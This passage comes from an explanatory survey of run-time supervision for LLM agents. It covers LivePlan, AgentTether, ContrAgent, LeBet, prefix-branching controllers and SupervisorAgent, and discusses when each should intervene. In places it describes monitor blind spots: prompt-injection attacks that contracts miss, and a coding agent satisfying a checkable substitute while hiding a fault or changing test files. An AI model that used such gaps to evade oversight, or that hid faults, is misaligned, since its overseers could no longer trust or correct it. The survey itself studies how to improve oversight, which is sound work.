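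LivePlan checks these records for ten warning signs. It blocks an action that skips an important phase, such as submitting a patch without validating it, or that continues a repeated cycle. A long stay in one phase or a return to an earlier action may be legitimate, so LivePlan lets the action run and adds advice to the agent's history. The rules take a few milliseconds to run. A stronger language model writes the advice, but if it has already advised the agent within the last five steps, the agent gets a prewritten message instead.

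Liu and colleagues set the limit for a stay in one phase at seven consecutive steps. They based it on the longest such stay in each of many unsupervised runs, which averaged 5.64 steps in runs that solved the task and 7.61 in runs that didn't. They conclude that seven separates normal progress from likely stagnation.

Two averages alone can't establish this, because it also depends on how much the runs vary, which Liu and colleagues don't report. If the longest stays in both groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 step, their length would separate solved from unsolved runs with an AUROC of about 0.92. With a standard deviation of 4 steps, the AUROC would be about 0.64. The lower figure seems more realistic, since some bugs require far more reading or testing than others.

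The full set of rules is also a poor predictor of failure. On SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports from GitHub, 78% of unsupervised runs contained at least one of the ten warning signs, and the agents solved about 50% of the tasks. Even if every failed run contained a warning sign, more than half of the successful runs must have contained one too.

LivePlan nevertheless raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 38.2% to 49.4% with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent, from 37.8% to 48.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 74.2% to 79.2% with MiniMax-M2.5. The average cost per task rose from 4 to 8 cents with DeepSeek-V3 and from 46 to 58 cents with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but fell from 30 to 25 cents with MiniMax-M2.5. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers increasingly regard SWE-bench Verified as outdated, but LivePlan also helped all three agents on the harder SWE-bench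 Pro.

A weak predictor can still be useful when a false alarm does little damage. After most false alarms from LivePlan, the agent has an extra message to read and can continue. Some of LivePlan's rules also improve the work whether or not the run was going to fail, because an agent that has to validate its patch may find a mistake in it.

On SWE-bench Pro, Liu and colleagues tested two reduced versions. One kept the rules but gave only advice written in advance. The other dropped the rules and had the stronger model review the run and advise the agent every five steps. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved:

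| Agent | No supervision | Prewritten advice | Advice every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8 | 25.0 | 28.8 | 34.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2 | 18.9 | 26.1 | 28.4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 58.0 |

Prewritten advice gave the smallest gains, so much of LivePlan's benefit comes from the stronger model's advice about the specific bug. Advice every five steps is a more useful comparison for judging the choice of signal. Across the three agents, this regular advice turned 99 failures into successes and LivePlan turned 92, but regular advice also turned 44 successes into failures, compared with 11 for LivePlan. The rules helped mainly by intervening in fewer healthy runs. They also meant the stronger model no longer had to decide whether anything was wrong, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better timing from that of a clearer task.

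Some of the gain may be luck, because an agent can fail a task once and solve it on the next attempt. When Liu and colleagues kept only the SWE-bench Pro tasks on which two unsupervised runs had the same outcome, LivePlan's gains for the three agents fell from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 percentage points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4. Each gain shrank by more than a third, although they describe the advantage as comparable to that in the full study. LivePlan still came first for all three agents.

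Two runs on Ansible, an automation tool, show how the seven-step rule can help or hurt. In one, DeepSeek-V3 had written an incomplete patch and was stuck testing it. LivePlan intervened at step 22, and the agent went back to the main code and submitted a correct patch at step 33. Without supervision, it had failed after 55 steps. In the other run, LivePlan flagged MiniMax-M2.5 at step 14 for spending too long reading code. Its advice was correct, but the agent followed only part of it and failed. Without supervision, the same agent had read code until step 24 and then solved the task.

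Progress rules depend heavily on how they divide up the work. If the coding agent makes forty edits without running a test, LivePlan's phase limit catches it early. If it runs the tests after each edit, the phase changes every time and the count never reaches the limit of seven, so only the rule about repeated cycles could raise an alarm. None of the rules measure whether an edit is right, so an agent can follow the plan fully while patching the wrong function and validating the patch with a weak test.

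### Drift from the task

A supervisor can also compare what the agent is doing with what it is supposed to do. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *AgentTether*, using simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a bank. Their system monitors an agent while it retries a task it has failed. Before the retry, the system diagnoses the failed run and gives the agent guidance. This initial guidance isn't enough, because agents gradually stop following it. In 173 retries with no further supervision, 71% of the agents were still following the guidance at step 5, and about half at step 13.

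AgentTether therefore compares each action with the original goal and the guidance. It converts the texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and scores how much they differ. A score above a set limit raises an alarm, and the limit is lower for actions that could do more damage. It is 0.35 for destructive actions such as deletions, 0.50 for ordinary actions, and 0.55 for searches and other information gathering. When a high-risk action exceeds its limit, a language model must confirm the drift before AgentTether intervenes.

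A useful search can look unrelated to the task, so after tool calls AgentTether uses a moving average of recent scores. In the usual form of such an average, with the weight of 0.3 that Zhao and colleagues give the latest score $d_t$, the average is

$$m_t = 0.3\,d_t + 0.7\,m_{t-1}.$$

If the average is 0.30 and one exploratory step scores 0.90, the average rises to 0.48, which is too low to trigger an alarm for an ordinary action. A second step with the same score raises it to about 0.61, which is high enough. Destructive actions have a lower limit, so 0.48 would already trigger an alarm for one. Averaging prevents false alarms but also delays true ones, and the lower limit shortens that delay for destructive actions, where it would do the most harm.

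The lower limit can't prevent the first destructive action, though, because AgentTether checks a tool call after the tool has run, just before the agent sees the result. If the agent closes the wrong bank account, the alarm can only affect what the agent does next.

The similarity score probably also misses many ordinary mistakes. In 65% of the failed banking runs, the original error was a wrong argument or procedure. A transfer of the wrong amount reads almost exactly like the correct one, and the coding agent's forty edits would all look relevant to fixing the tests.

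Supervising the second attempt rescued 13 banking tasks and spoiled 3 compared with giving guidance alone, a statistically significant gain. It made little difference on the shop tasks and no net difference on the airline tasks. In the logs of the rescued banking tasks, though, most interventions were reminders about corrective steps the agent hadn't yet taken. These reminders come from another of AgentTether's checks, so the experiment supports supervising the second attempt but barely tests the similarity score. It also covers only tasks the agent had failed before. A supervisor on a first attempt would have no diagnosis to work from and would have to avoid disturbing many runs that were going well.

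### Contracts over tool calls

Some requirements are exact enough to check without a similarity score. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, which checks an agent's tool calls against formal contracts. Each contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. A contract for refunds might assume that a policy service provides valid authorization, and guarantee that the agent never refunds more than the authorized amount.

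The contracts combine checkable facts, such as which tool the agent called and with what arguments, with logical operators for time. If $r$ means that the agent issues a refund and $c$ that it checks the policy, the rule that a refund must come after a policy check is

$$(\neg r \; U \; c) \lor G\,\neg r.$$

$U$ means "until" and $G$ means "always", so either no refund happens until a policy check does, or no refund ever happens. Counters allow rules such as "at most two transfers in a session".

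ContrAgent checks each proposed call before it runs and blocks the first one that would violate a contract beyond repair. If the refund limit is $42 and the agent proposes $50, the tool never receives the call. The agent gets a message that identifies the contract and explains the problem, and it can then propose something else.

Separating assumptions from guarantees helps developers diagnose failures. In the earlier example, tests fail because a database is down. If the contract lists a working database as an assumption, the failure would count as a broken assumption, and a developer would know to repair the database rather than rewrite the agent's instructions.

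Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on customer-service procedures in seven settings, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of them work at the company whose software ContrAgent grew out of. An unsupervised agent completed 91% of the tasks that the procedures allowed, but correctly refused only 32% of those they forbade. With contracts, the agent completed 90% of the allowed tasks and refused 98% of the forbidden ones. When a language model judged every call instead, the agent also refused 98% of the forbidden tasks, but completed only 24% of the allowed ones. The contracts added 0.135 seconds to a typical task, compared with 1.34 seconds for the language model. The benchmark suits contracts well because its procedures are explicit, so Xiao and colleagues could translate them directly into rules.

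Many requirements are harder to express as contracts. A contract can't use facts that the supervisor can't access. For another customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts for 37 policy rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out rules that required a database lookup. Contracts over tool calls also can't cover the meaning of free text. In tests where attackers hid instructions in emails and other material the agent read, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call. Some worked through the agent's reply instead. The other 18% used tool calls whose arguments were legitimate values.

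Some obligations are impossible to enforce at a particular step. If the agent must eventually send a confirmation after each refund, an unfinished run never violates the rule, since the agent could still send the confirmation. ContrAgent can only remind the agent at the end of the session. To enforce the rule earlier, someone would have to make it stricter, for instance by requiring the confirmation to be the agent's very next action.

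For the coding agent, a contract could forbid changes to the test files or require a test run before submission. "Repair the fault instead of hiding it" can't be a contract unless someone finds a checkable substitute, and the agent might satisfy the substitute while still hiding the fault. Some rules will also be missing because nobody thought to write them. In recorded runs from the seven settings, the contracts caught about 75% of the unsafe runs. Xiao and colleagues found that correcting the most influential of the facts the contracts check would add only 0.3 points, and they attributed the remaining gap to missing rules.

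### Learned critics and language-model reviewers

A learned critic is a model trained on past runs to score new ones, so people don't have to write every rule. It can pick up combinations of signs that nobody would have listed, but it needs many recorded runs and may do badly on tasks unlike them. Critics can rank runs very well, with one reaching an AUROC of 0.94, but a good ranking doesn't guarantee that acting on it will help.

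Most critics need examples of failure to train on, but AgentTether diagnoses failed runs with a network trained only on 21,143 successful ones, mostly software and command-line tasks. The network scores how surprising each step is compared with normal work. Without it, the share of failed tasks that AgentTether repaired dropped from 69% to 46%. But in the banking runs, the step ranked most suspicious was typically 5.5 steps from the first visible violation, hardly better than the 6.0 steps for a simple rule based on the end of the run. Surprise is also an imperfect sign of error, since a clever solution may be unusual and a common mistake may look normal.

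The broadest signal is the judgement of a language model that reads the agent's work. This reviewer could notice that the coding agent's theory contradicts the error log, even if nobody had written a rule about error logs. It might read the agent's chain of thought for intentions that the actions don't reveal, or it might see only the actions, so that the agent's explanations can't influence it.

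A reviewer's verdicts are less predictable than a fixed rule's, and a reviewer can flag a problem that isn't there or miss a real one. Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked both to find problems and to give advice tends to find a problem. In one of their runs with advice every five steps, the agent had the faulty code in front of it at step 10, but the reviewer wrongly concluded that it hadn't found the bug and told it to keep exploring. When the reviewer suggested a patch after step 15, the agent had already decided to finish, and it failed the task.

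With any of these signals, the supervisor can judge single actions or the trajectory so far. Judging one action requires little reading and can prevent harm. It is enough to catch a command that deletes a production database, but not a fault that lies in the sequence of actions. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs in which every call was acceptable by itself, including one with a refund before the policy check and one with too many transfers. A check without memory of earlier calls can't detect any of the four, and it would miss the coding agent's forty edits for the same reason.

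Rereading the whole trajectory at every step would solve this, but carrying forward only what the judgement requires takes less compute. ContrAgent keeps the unfinished part of each rule and a few counters, so checking a call takes no longer at step 400 than at step 4. A language-model reviewer can't reduce a run to counters without losing the detail that makes its reviews useful, so it may be better to trigger the reviewer with a signal that takes little compute.

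LivePlan divides the work in this way, and its results on SWE-bench Pro indicate how much reading that saves. The stronger model still gave advice in 83% to 94% of runs, but it intervened only 1.5 to 3.0 times per run on average, depending on the agent, compared with 3.3 to 7.4 times when it gave advice every five steps.

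## Deciding when to intervene

A supervisor with a good signal still needs a rule for acting on it. The usual rule is to intervene when the failure score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.7 and the coding agent scores 0.82 at step 40, the supervisor intervenes.

This rule considers only the failure score, which estimates what will happen if the agent continues. The supervisor also has to know what an intervention would change. Suppose the coding agent keeps editing the wrong file because it has misread an error message. A stronger model might read the message correctly and repair the tests in a few steps. But if the agent has deleted the only copy of some data that the tests need, the stronger model will fail too. Both runs could have the same failure score, but a handoff is worthwhile only in the first.

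### The advantage of intervening

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, put this in terms of expected utility. Let $U_a(h)$ be the utility of the outcome if the supervisor takes action $a$ after prefix $h$, with costs subtracted, and let $Q_a(h) = E[U_a(h) \mid h]$ be its expected value. The failure score estimates

$$p_{\text{fail}}(h) = \Pr(U_{\text{continue}}(h) \le 0 \mid h),$$

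while the advantage of an intervention $i$ is

$$A_i(h) = Q_i(h) - Q_{\text{continue}}(h).$$

If the supervisor can only continue or intervene, it should intervene when the advantage is positive. If it has several options, it should take the action with the highest $Q_a(h)$. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) also treats the advantage as the quantity that matters for control.

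Suppose a successful repair adds 1 to the agent's score, continuing subtracts 0.20, a handoff subtracts 0.30 and quitting adds 0. In states A and B, the agent would succeed alone with probability 0.18, so both have a failure score of 0.82. A handoff would succeed with probability 0.70 in A and 0.20 in B.

| State | Continue | Hand off | Quit | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 0 | Hand off |
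| B | 0.18 − 0.20 = −0.02 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 | 0 | Quit |

Moving the threshold doesn't solve this. In a third state, C, the agent would succeed alone with probability 0.60, and a stronger model would succeed with probability 0.95. Continuing is worth 0.40 and handing off is worth 0.65, so the supervisor should hand off even though the failure score is only 0.40. Any threshold low enough to trigger a handoff in C also triggers one in B, where handing off is the worst option.

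A failure threshold is the right rule in some settings. If a handoff succeeded with probability 0.70 in every state, it would always be worth 0.40, and the supervisor should hand off whenever the failure probability exceeded 0.40. A threshold also works for choosing between continuing and quitting, because quitting is always worth 0. With these costs, quitting is better than continuing when the failure probability exceeds 0.80. The rule stops working when an intervention works much better in some high-risk states than in others.

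Zhang and colleagues call a score sufficient for control if some rule that reads only the score always picks a best action. With two actions, the score only has to determine whether the advantage is positive or negative. If A and B are equally common, a supervisor that can tell them apart earns 0.20 on average, from 0.40 in A and 0 in B. A supervisor that sees only the score of 0.82 has to treat them alike, so its best policy is to hand off every time, which earns 0.15 on average. It loses the other 0.05 because the score isn't sufficient, and a more accurate estimate of the failure probability wouldn't recover it.

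### Running the alternatives from the same point

Estimating an advantage requires the outcomes of actions that nobody took. If the coding agent continued from step 40 and failed, the log of the run contains no evidence about whether a handoff would have worked.

Zhang and colleagues obtain these outcomes by prefix branching. They record a run, choose a decision point, replay the run up to it and check that the replay matches the original at every step. From that point they run a separate branch for each action: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. They then train a controller to choose among these actions using only the prefix, the part of the run before the decision point. Once deployed, the controller runs no branches, and each decision takes 1.4 milliseconds.

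The main experiment used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with two small models (Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) as the agents and a limit of 20 steps. Success scored 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, minus 0.05 for a handoff and 0.01 for each step. The expert, a planner built into the simulation, failed only if it could find no plan from the current state or had too few steps left to finish. The controller's input was 26 simple features of the prefix, such as the number of steps so far, the type of the latest action and the agent's stated confidence.

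The experiment consisted of 26 runs, each with its own training and test tasks for one agent and random seed. Zhang and colleagues measured regret, which is how far the utility of the chosen action fell below that of the best branch. To isolate the effect of the training target, they kept the features, the type of predictor and the method of setting thresholds fixed, and changed only what the predictor learned to estimate. They also repeated the comparison in 8 further runs with decision points spread evenly through each task:

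| What the predictor learned to estimate | Regret, main experiment | Regret, spread-out decision points |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails if it continues | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| Advantage of the expert over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| Utility of handing off | 0.094 | 0.098 |
| Utility of handing off and of continuing | 0.069 | 0.095 |

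(The last row needs a different decision rule because it has two predictions.) Replacing failure labels with the utility of handing off removed about four fifths of the regret in the main experiment. The failure score was a reasonable predictor of failure, with an AUROC of 0.74 and fairly good calibration in the version that Zhang and colleagues would deploy. But when it was above 0.7, the best action was to hand off on 46% of prefixes and to quit on 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups. With the spread-out decision points, the deployed failure-score rule did slightly worse than handing off every time (0.286 against 0.263).

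The advantage did worse than the utility of handing off because the supervisor can also quit. The advantage of a handoff over continuing is enough to choose between those two actions, but not to determine whether continuing is worthwhile. In state B, the advantage is −0.08 and the supervisor should quit. If continuing were worth 0.50 and a handoff 0.42 in another state, the advantage would again be −0.08, but the agent should continue.

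Predicting the utility of handing off worked well by itself partly because this expert was very capable. If even the expert would fail, the task probably could not be saved, so a low prediction was also a reason to quit. Zhang and colleagues then tried an expert that took two steps and stopped, leaving the task as it stood. Predicting only the utility of handing off now gave a regret of 0.316, worse than the 0.232 for failure labels, while predicting both utilities gave 0.106. These averages come from only six runs, but they support estimating the value of each available action rather than looking for a single best score.

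### Why recalibration doesn't help

Better calibration may not fix a failure score that leads to bad decisions. Recalibration usually passes the score through an increasing function, which might change 0.82 to 0.75. The score would become 0.75 in both A and B, so the supervisor still couldn't distinguish them. An increasing function also keeps the scores in the same order, so every threshold on the new score selects the same runs as some threshold on the old one.

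Zhang and colleagues tested this on the pooled data from the main experiment. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from scores to probabilities, cut the calibration error of the agents' stated confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318 after they chose new thresholds. Isotonic regression, which fits a staircase instead, gave some different failure scores the same value and raised their regret from 0.358 to 0.462. Before any recalibration, the badly calibrated confidence led to better decisions than the well-calibrated failure score.

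This argument assumes that the supervisor's designers can set the threshold freely. Calibration still matters if they fixed the threshold in advance, or if the supervisor puts probabilities directly into a calculation like the one for A and B. That calculation also needs a calibrated probability that a handoff will succeed.

### A handoff to a real model

Most work has no built-in planner that could take over, so Zhang and colleagues retrained their controllers with GPT-5.4 in that role, then tested them on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. The controllers chose again after every step, and once they handed a task over, GPT-5.4 finished it.

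| Policy | Handoffs | Success | Failure | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24.0% | 76.0% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 0% | −0.391 |
| Failure-score threshold | 48.0% | 37.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% | −0.146 |
| Controller trained on branches | 35.0% | 45.0% | 26.7% | 28.3% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on branches made fewer handoffs than the failure-score rule and succeeded more often. It also had higher utility in all six runs of the test. The two policies quit about equally often, but of the tasks they didn't quit, the controller completed 63% and the failure-score rule 51%. The controller even succeeded more often than a policy of always handing off, presumably because the small agents could finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

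A policy that quit every task at the first opportunity would have scored −0.010, better than the failure-score rule and only 0.030 below the controller. Zhang and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 0.030 difference. These agents fail often, and a failure lowers the score as much as a success raises it, so much of a supervisor's possible gain here comes from quitting hopeless tasks. The test didn't include a controller that learned only when to quit, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from better quitting and how much from better handoffs.

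The method also requires returning to an earlier state. It suits a coding agent in a sandbox, because a developer can restore the files as they were at step 40 and try a handoff. It doesn't suit an agent that has emailed a customer, because the email can't be undone. Collecting both outcomes from a prefix took about twice as long as collecting one, although in a separate ALFWorld experiment, running only a quarter of the extra branches preserved 92% of the gain.

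The gains also depend on having an intervention that works. On two sets of reasoning questions, GSM8K and HotpotQA, the intervention was to have the same model work out its answer again with a tool. Training on branches lowered regret only from 0.423 to 0.394 on GSM8K and from 0.436 to 0.417 on HotpotQA, and the HotpotQA difference could be chance. When Zhang and colleagues substituted an intervention that always gave the right answer, the gain on GSM8K grew from 0.028 to 0.127, which suggests that the weak intervention had limited the gain there. The gain on HotpotQA hardly changed, perhaps because the failure score already contained most of the information needed for the decision. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) analyzed mid-run corrections and found that how many failing runs an intervention recovers and how many healthy ones it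 disrupts matter more than the accuracy of the prediction.

The offline branches can also understate the value of letting the agent continue. In those branches the agent continued to the end of the task, but a live supervisor that lets the agent continue can still intervene one step later. Suppose that in state A one more step, costing 0.02 of the 0.20, would reveal whether the agent would succeed alone. The supervisor would let it finish if so and otherwise hand off, still with a 0.70 chance of success. Waiting would then be worth about 0.46, compared with 0.40 for handing off immediately. A supervisor trained on all-or-nothing branches may therefore intervene too early. The backward calculation used for stopping an anytime algorithm takes such later choices into account.

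### One run, many chances for a false alarm

Checking after every step also makes false alarms more likely, because each check can raise one. Suppose each check has a 1% chance of flagging a healthy run. If the errors were independent, a healthy run of 40 steps would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Successive prefixes of a run share most of their text, so the errors are probably correlated and the true figure is likely to be lower. Still, an error rate measured on single checks can greatly understate how often the supervisor interrupts healthy runs.

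Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, therefore define the false-alarm risk over the whole run, as the probability that the monitor flags a healthy run at any step. The simplest way to control it is to set the threshold using whole runs too. For each healthy run on record, a developer finds the highest failure score it ever reached, then chooses a threshold that few of these peaks exceed. In one version of the method, if $k$ of $n$ healthy runs exceed the threshold, the developer requires

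$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable risk. With 99 healthy runs and a target of 5%, at most four peaks may exceed the threshold. With fewer than 19 healthy runs, no useful threshold can meet that target. The resulting limit holds on average over the possible sets of recorded runs, and only if future runs resemble the recorded ones.

A threshold of this kind reacts to a single bad reading, whereas sequential tests accumulate evidence over the run. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), a paper on detecting leaks in cryptography, explains one family of these tests through a gambler who bets against the hypothesis being tested. When monitoring an agent, the hypothesis is that the run is healthy. The gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets at every step that the next reading will look bad, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the run were healthy.

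A gambler can't expect to profit from such odds, whatever the plan for when to stop. So if the run is healthy, the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1 in 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped on reaching 100 would make a profit on average. The supervisor can therefore check the gambler's wealth after every step and intervene when it reaches $1/\alpha$, with at most an $\alpha$ chance of a false alarm over the whole run. This limit follows from Ville's inequality. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces testing by betting to the work of Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

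### Learning what to bet on

The bet is useful only if the readings differ between healthy and failing runs. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, which learns a monitor from recorded runs, aiming to make its readings differ in this way, and then bets on the monitor's output.

The monitor is a list of rules, and it fires at a step if any rule holds. Each rule combines one or more conditions on the agent's steps so far, such as "at least 8 repeated failed actions occur in the last 50 steps". A language model proposed conditions based on tool errors, repeated actions, edits and tests, and Chen and colleagues expanded these to 5,356 conditions. A search procedure then tried adding and removing rules and conditions, and kept the best set of rules it found.

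LeBet searches for a monitor that fires persistently in failing runs and less often in successful ones. At each step from 50 onwards, it computes the share of steps so far on which the monitor has fired. It takes the highest share for each successful run and the lowest for each failing run, and tries to maximize the gap between the two groups. Because no monitor separates all runs, the search was allowed to ignore up to 10% of the successes and 60% of the failures. With the final monitor, the share stayed at or below 0.68 in at least 31 of 34 successful training runs and at or above 0.88 in at least 59 of 146 failing ones.

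LeBet takes the midpoint of the two levels, 0.78, as its reference level $p_0$. If $X_s$ is 1 when the monitor fires at step $s$ and 0 when it doesn't, the gambler's wealth after $t$ steps is

$$E_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t} \frac{e^{\lambda X_s}}{1 - p_0 + p_0 e^{\lambda}}.$$

The stake $\lambda$ determines how much the gambler risks at each step. If the monitor fires with probability $p_0$, each factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. Chen and colleagues used a stake of about 0.328, at which wealth rises by 6.5% when the monitor fires and falls by 23% when it doesn't. The supervisor stops the run if wealth reaches 100, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.01$.

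With these numbers, the supervisor is slow to intervene. Even if the monitor fires at every step, wealth doesn't reach 100 until step 73. At step 40 it is at most about 12.6, so the supervisor could not yet stop the coding agent that keeps editing one file. The delay is longer when trouble begins late. If the monitor stays silent for the first 40 steps, it then has to fire about 240 times in a row before the supervisor intervenes. SOMA's running score for overthinking avoids this problem because it can't fall below zero, but for the same reason it lacks the gambler's limit on false alarms over a long run.

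LeBet's upper bound on the false alarm rate is higher than 1%. Some healthy runs trigger the monitor more often than the reference level allows, and the betting argument doesn't limit the chance of stopping them by mistake. If their share is at most $\epsilon_0$, the overall chance of a false stop is at most $\epsilon_0 + \alpha$, which would be 11% with the settings used here.

Even the 11% figure depends on the reference level being right for future runs, and Chen and colleagues had to estimate that level from the same recorded runs they used to learn the rules. They prove a limit on the false-stop rate that accounts for this under two assumptions. Past and future runs with the same outcome must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and removing one training run must rarely change the monitor's behaviour much. A new version of the agent could break the first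 assumption. The limit is also loose for small samples. With 34 successful training runs, the simplified formula in *Learn then Bet* allows a false-stop rate above 35% at 95% confidence, even if the learned rules are perfectly stable.

### What LeBet stopped

Chen and colleagues tested LeBet with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 real bug reports. They used 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. Of the evaluation runs, 98 would have failed and 22 would have succeeded.

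LeBet stopped 29 of the failing runs, a detection rate of about 30%, and 3 of the 22 successful runs, a false-positive rate of 13.6%. With so few successes, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 35%. About 91% of the stops were correct, but 82% of all the runs failed, so stopping runs at random would have been correct almost as often.

Stopping early saved 34% of the tokens the agent would otherwise have used. Among the runs that continued to the end, the success rate rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but only because fewer failing runs reached the end. The number of successes fell from 22 to 19, and the tokens used per successful repair fell by about 24%. Stopping early is worthwhile if failed runs are expensive and the user can try again later, but not if each lost repair matters more than the tokens saved.

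In two runs of the evaluation, the monitor fired at every step, so LeBet stopped both at step 73, the earliest step possible, although only one would have failed. In that run, the agent repeatedly attempted an edit whose source text didn't exist in the file. In the successful run, the agent changed a default file permission at step 19, and by step 28 its test showed that the change had the intended effect. One of the rules that kept firing in the successful run depended partly on the number of tool errors in the first 20 steps. Once the agent had made two such errors, that part of the rule stayed satisfied whatever the agent did later.

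The false alarm on the successful run might have done no harm if the supervisor had submitted the agent's current patch when it stopped the run. In LeBet's tests, an alarm always meant stopping, and a run counted as needing intervention if it would have failed. Failure labels make sense for stopping, because quitting has a fixed value. They would not be enough for a handoff, because they don't show whether it would rescue the run. LeBet lets developers change which runs count as needing intervention, so a developer could use prefix branching to label the runs that a handoff would rescue, and then learn from those labels when to hand off. Neither paper tests this combination.

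Accumulating evidence isn't always better than using a single well-chosen threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared thresholds set on whole runs with two versions of e-valuator, a sequential test, using the same signals. On mathematics problems, e-valuator found more of the wrong solutions but flagged them much later than the thresholds, which flagged them about halfway through. One version of e-valuator also exceeded its false-alarm limit at the two strictest settings with one of the models. On conversations in which people tried to elicit harmful output, the thresholds again triggered earlier.

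The quality of the signal mattered more than the choice between these methods. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors that used a separate model to check each step of a math solution caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while monitors that used the solving model's own token probabilities caught about half. Lin, Lan and colleagues found a similar weakness in agents' stated confidence. Over runs of up to 50 steps, it did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone, and averaging it over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the run.

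Schirmer and colleagues tested written answers and conversations, not agents that use tools, but the difference in speed suggests how to divide the work. If a coding agent is about to delete a production database, the supervisor has to act on one alarming reading. If the agent keeps editing the same file, even forty times, each edit is harmless, and waiting for more evidence wastes only a few more steps.

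## Choosing what the intervention does

Once the supervisor decides at step 40 that the coding agent needs help, it could add a line of advice to the error log, undo the last edit, give the task to a stronger model or end the run. These options differ mainly in how much of the work they leave to the agent. Advice changes only what the agent reads, and the agent may follow just part of it, as one agent did with LivePlan's advice. Ending the run doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, but it leaves the tests unrepaired.

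The more an intervention takes away from the agent, the less it depends on the agent's cooperation, and the more it depends on the supervisor being right and having something better to offer. The table starts with the interventions that leave the agent the most freedom:

| Intervention | When it fits | What it needs | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | The agent is capable but has overlooked something | An agent that follows advice | The advice is wrong or has no effect |
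| Corrected observation | A tool's output is false or far too long | A supervisor that can tell which parts matter | The new version omits or invents a detail |
| Separate verification | The run lacks a fact that someone could look up | Evidence from outside the run | The verifier makes the same mistake as the agent |
| Rollback | The last step made things worse | A reversible environment | The agent repeats the step |
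| Specialised handler | The trouble is of a familiar kind | A correct diagnosis | The handler treats the wrong problem |
| Handoff | The task is too hard for the agent | A competent expert who is available | The expert fails too, or arrives too late |
| Switch to a fallback | The next step could do serious harm | A safe state and enough time to reach it | The switch comes too late, or so often that no work gets done |
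| Stop | No other option is worth its cost | A state that is safe to leave | The run would have succeeded, or the work is left half done |

### Notes, corrections and checks

SupervisorAgent, the system presented in *Stop Wasting Your Tokens*, uses only the three mildest of these, plus the option of leaving the agent alone. After each step, a filter made of ordinary code determines whether a language model should review what happened. The filter checks for an explicit error, then for signs of inefficiency, and then for a tool output longer than 3,000 characters. The inefficiency check triggers when the agent has made the same tool call five times in a row or when another eight steps have passed. (These two thresholds are for GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools.) If nothing triggers the filter, the agent continues and the supervisor uses no tokens.

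The coding agent's forty edits would probably not count as repeated calls, because each one changes the file differently. The eight-step timer would still trigger a review at steps 8, 16, 24, 32 and 40.

The reviewer's options depend on what triggered the review. After an inefficiency alarm, it can approve the agent's behaviour or give guidance. Approval has to be available because the timer goes off whether or not anything is wrong, and the reviewer is told that the alarm is "a flag for you to review, NOT a confirmation of a problem". This wording might make the reviewer less likely to behave like the model in LivePlan's rival, which Liu and colleagues noticed usually found a problem when asked to look for one. After an error, the reviewer can't approve and must give guidance, correct the observation or run a verification. When an output is too long, it can only correct the observation,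 which here means condensing it.

Guidance goes at the end of the tool's output and leaves the rest intact. A verification sends a question to another agent that has its own tools and adds the findings to the output. A correction replaces the whole output and includes a note that the supervisor changed it.

Correcting an observation can do more damage than giving bad advice. Suppose the coding agent's test log is 10,000 characters long and one line names the file that contains the fault. If the supervisor condenses the log and omits that line, the agent loses the clue that could have ended its forty edits. If the supervisor gave bad advice instead, the agent would still have the full log to check it against. SupervisorAgent's designers found that apparent noise, such as the structure of a web page or a sign that text had been cut off, was useful to agents, and that removing too much of it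 could hurt their performance. In one agent system, single outputs ran to more than 200,000 characters, and the supervisor risked omitting or inventing important details when it condensed them.

The reviewer can also give at most two pieces of guidance per subtask, so that it doesn't keep advising an agent that doesn't respond. If the reviewer had advised the coding agent at steps 8 and 16, then at step 40 it could only approve. A supervisor for long runs would need a stronger intervention at that point.

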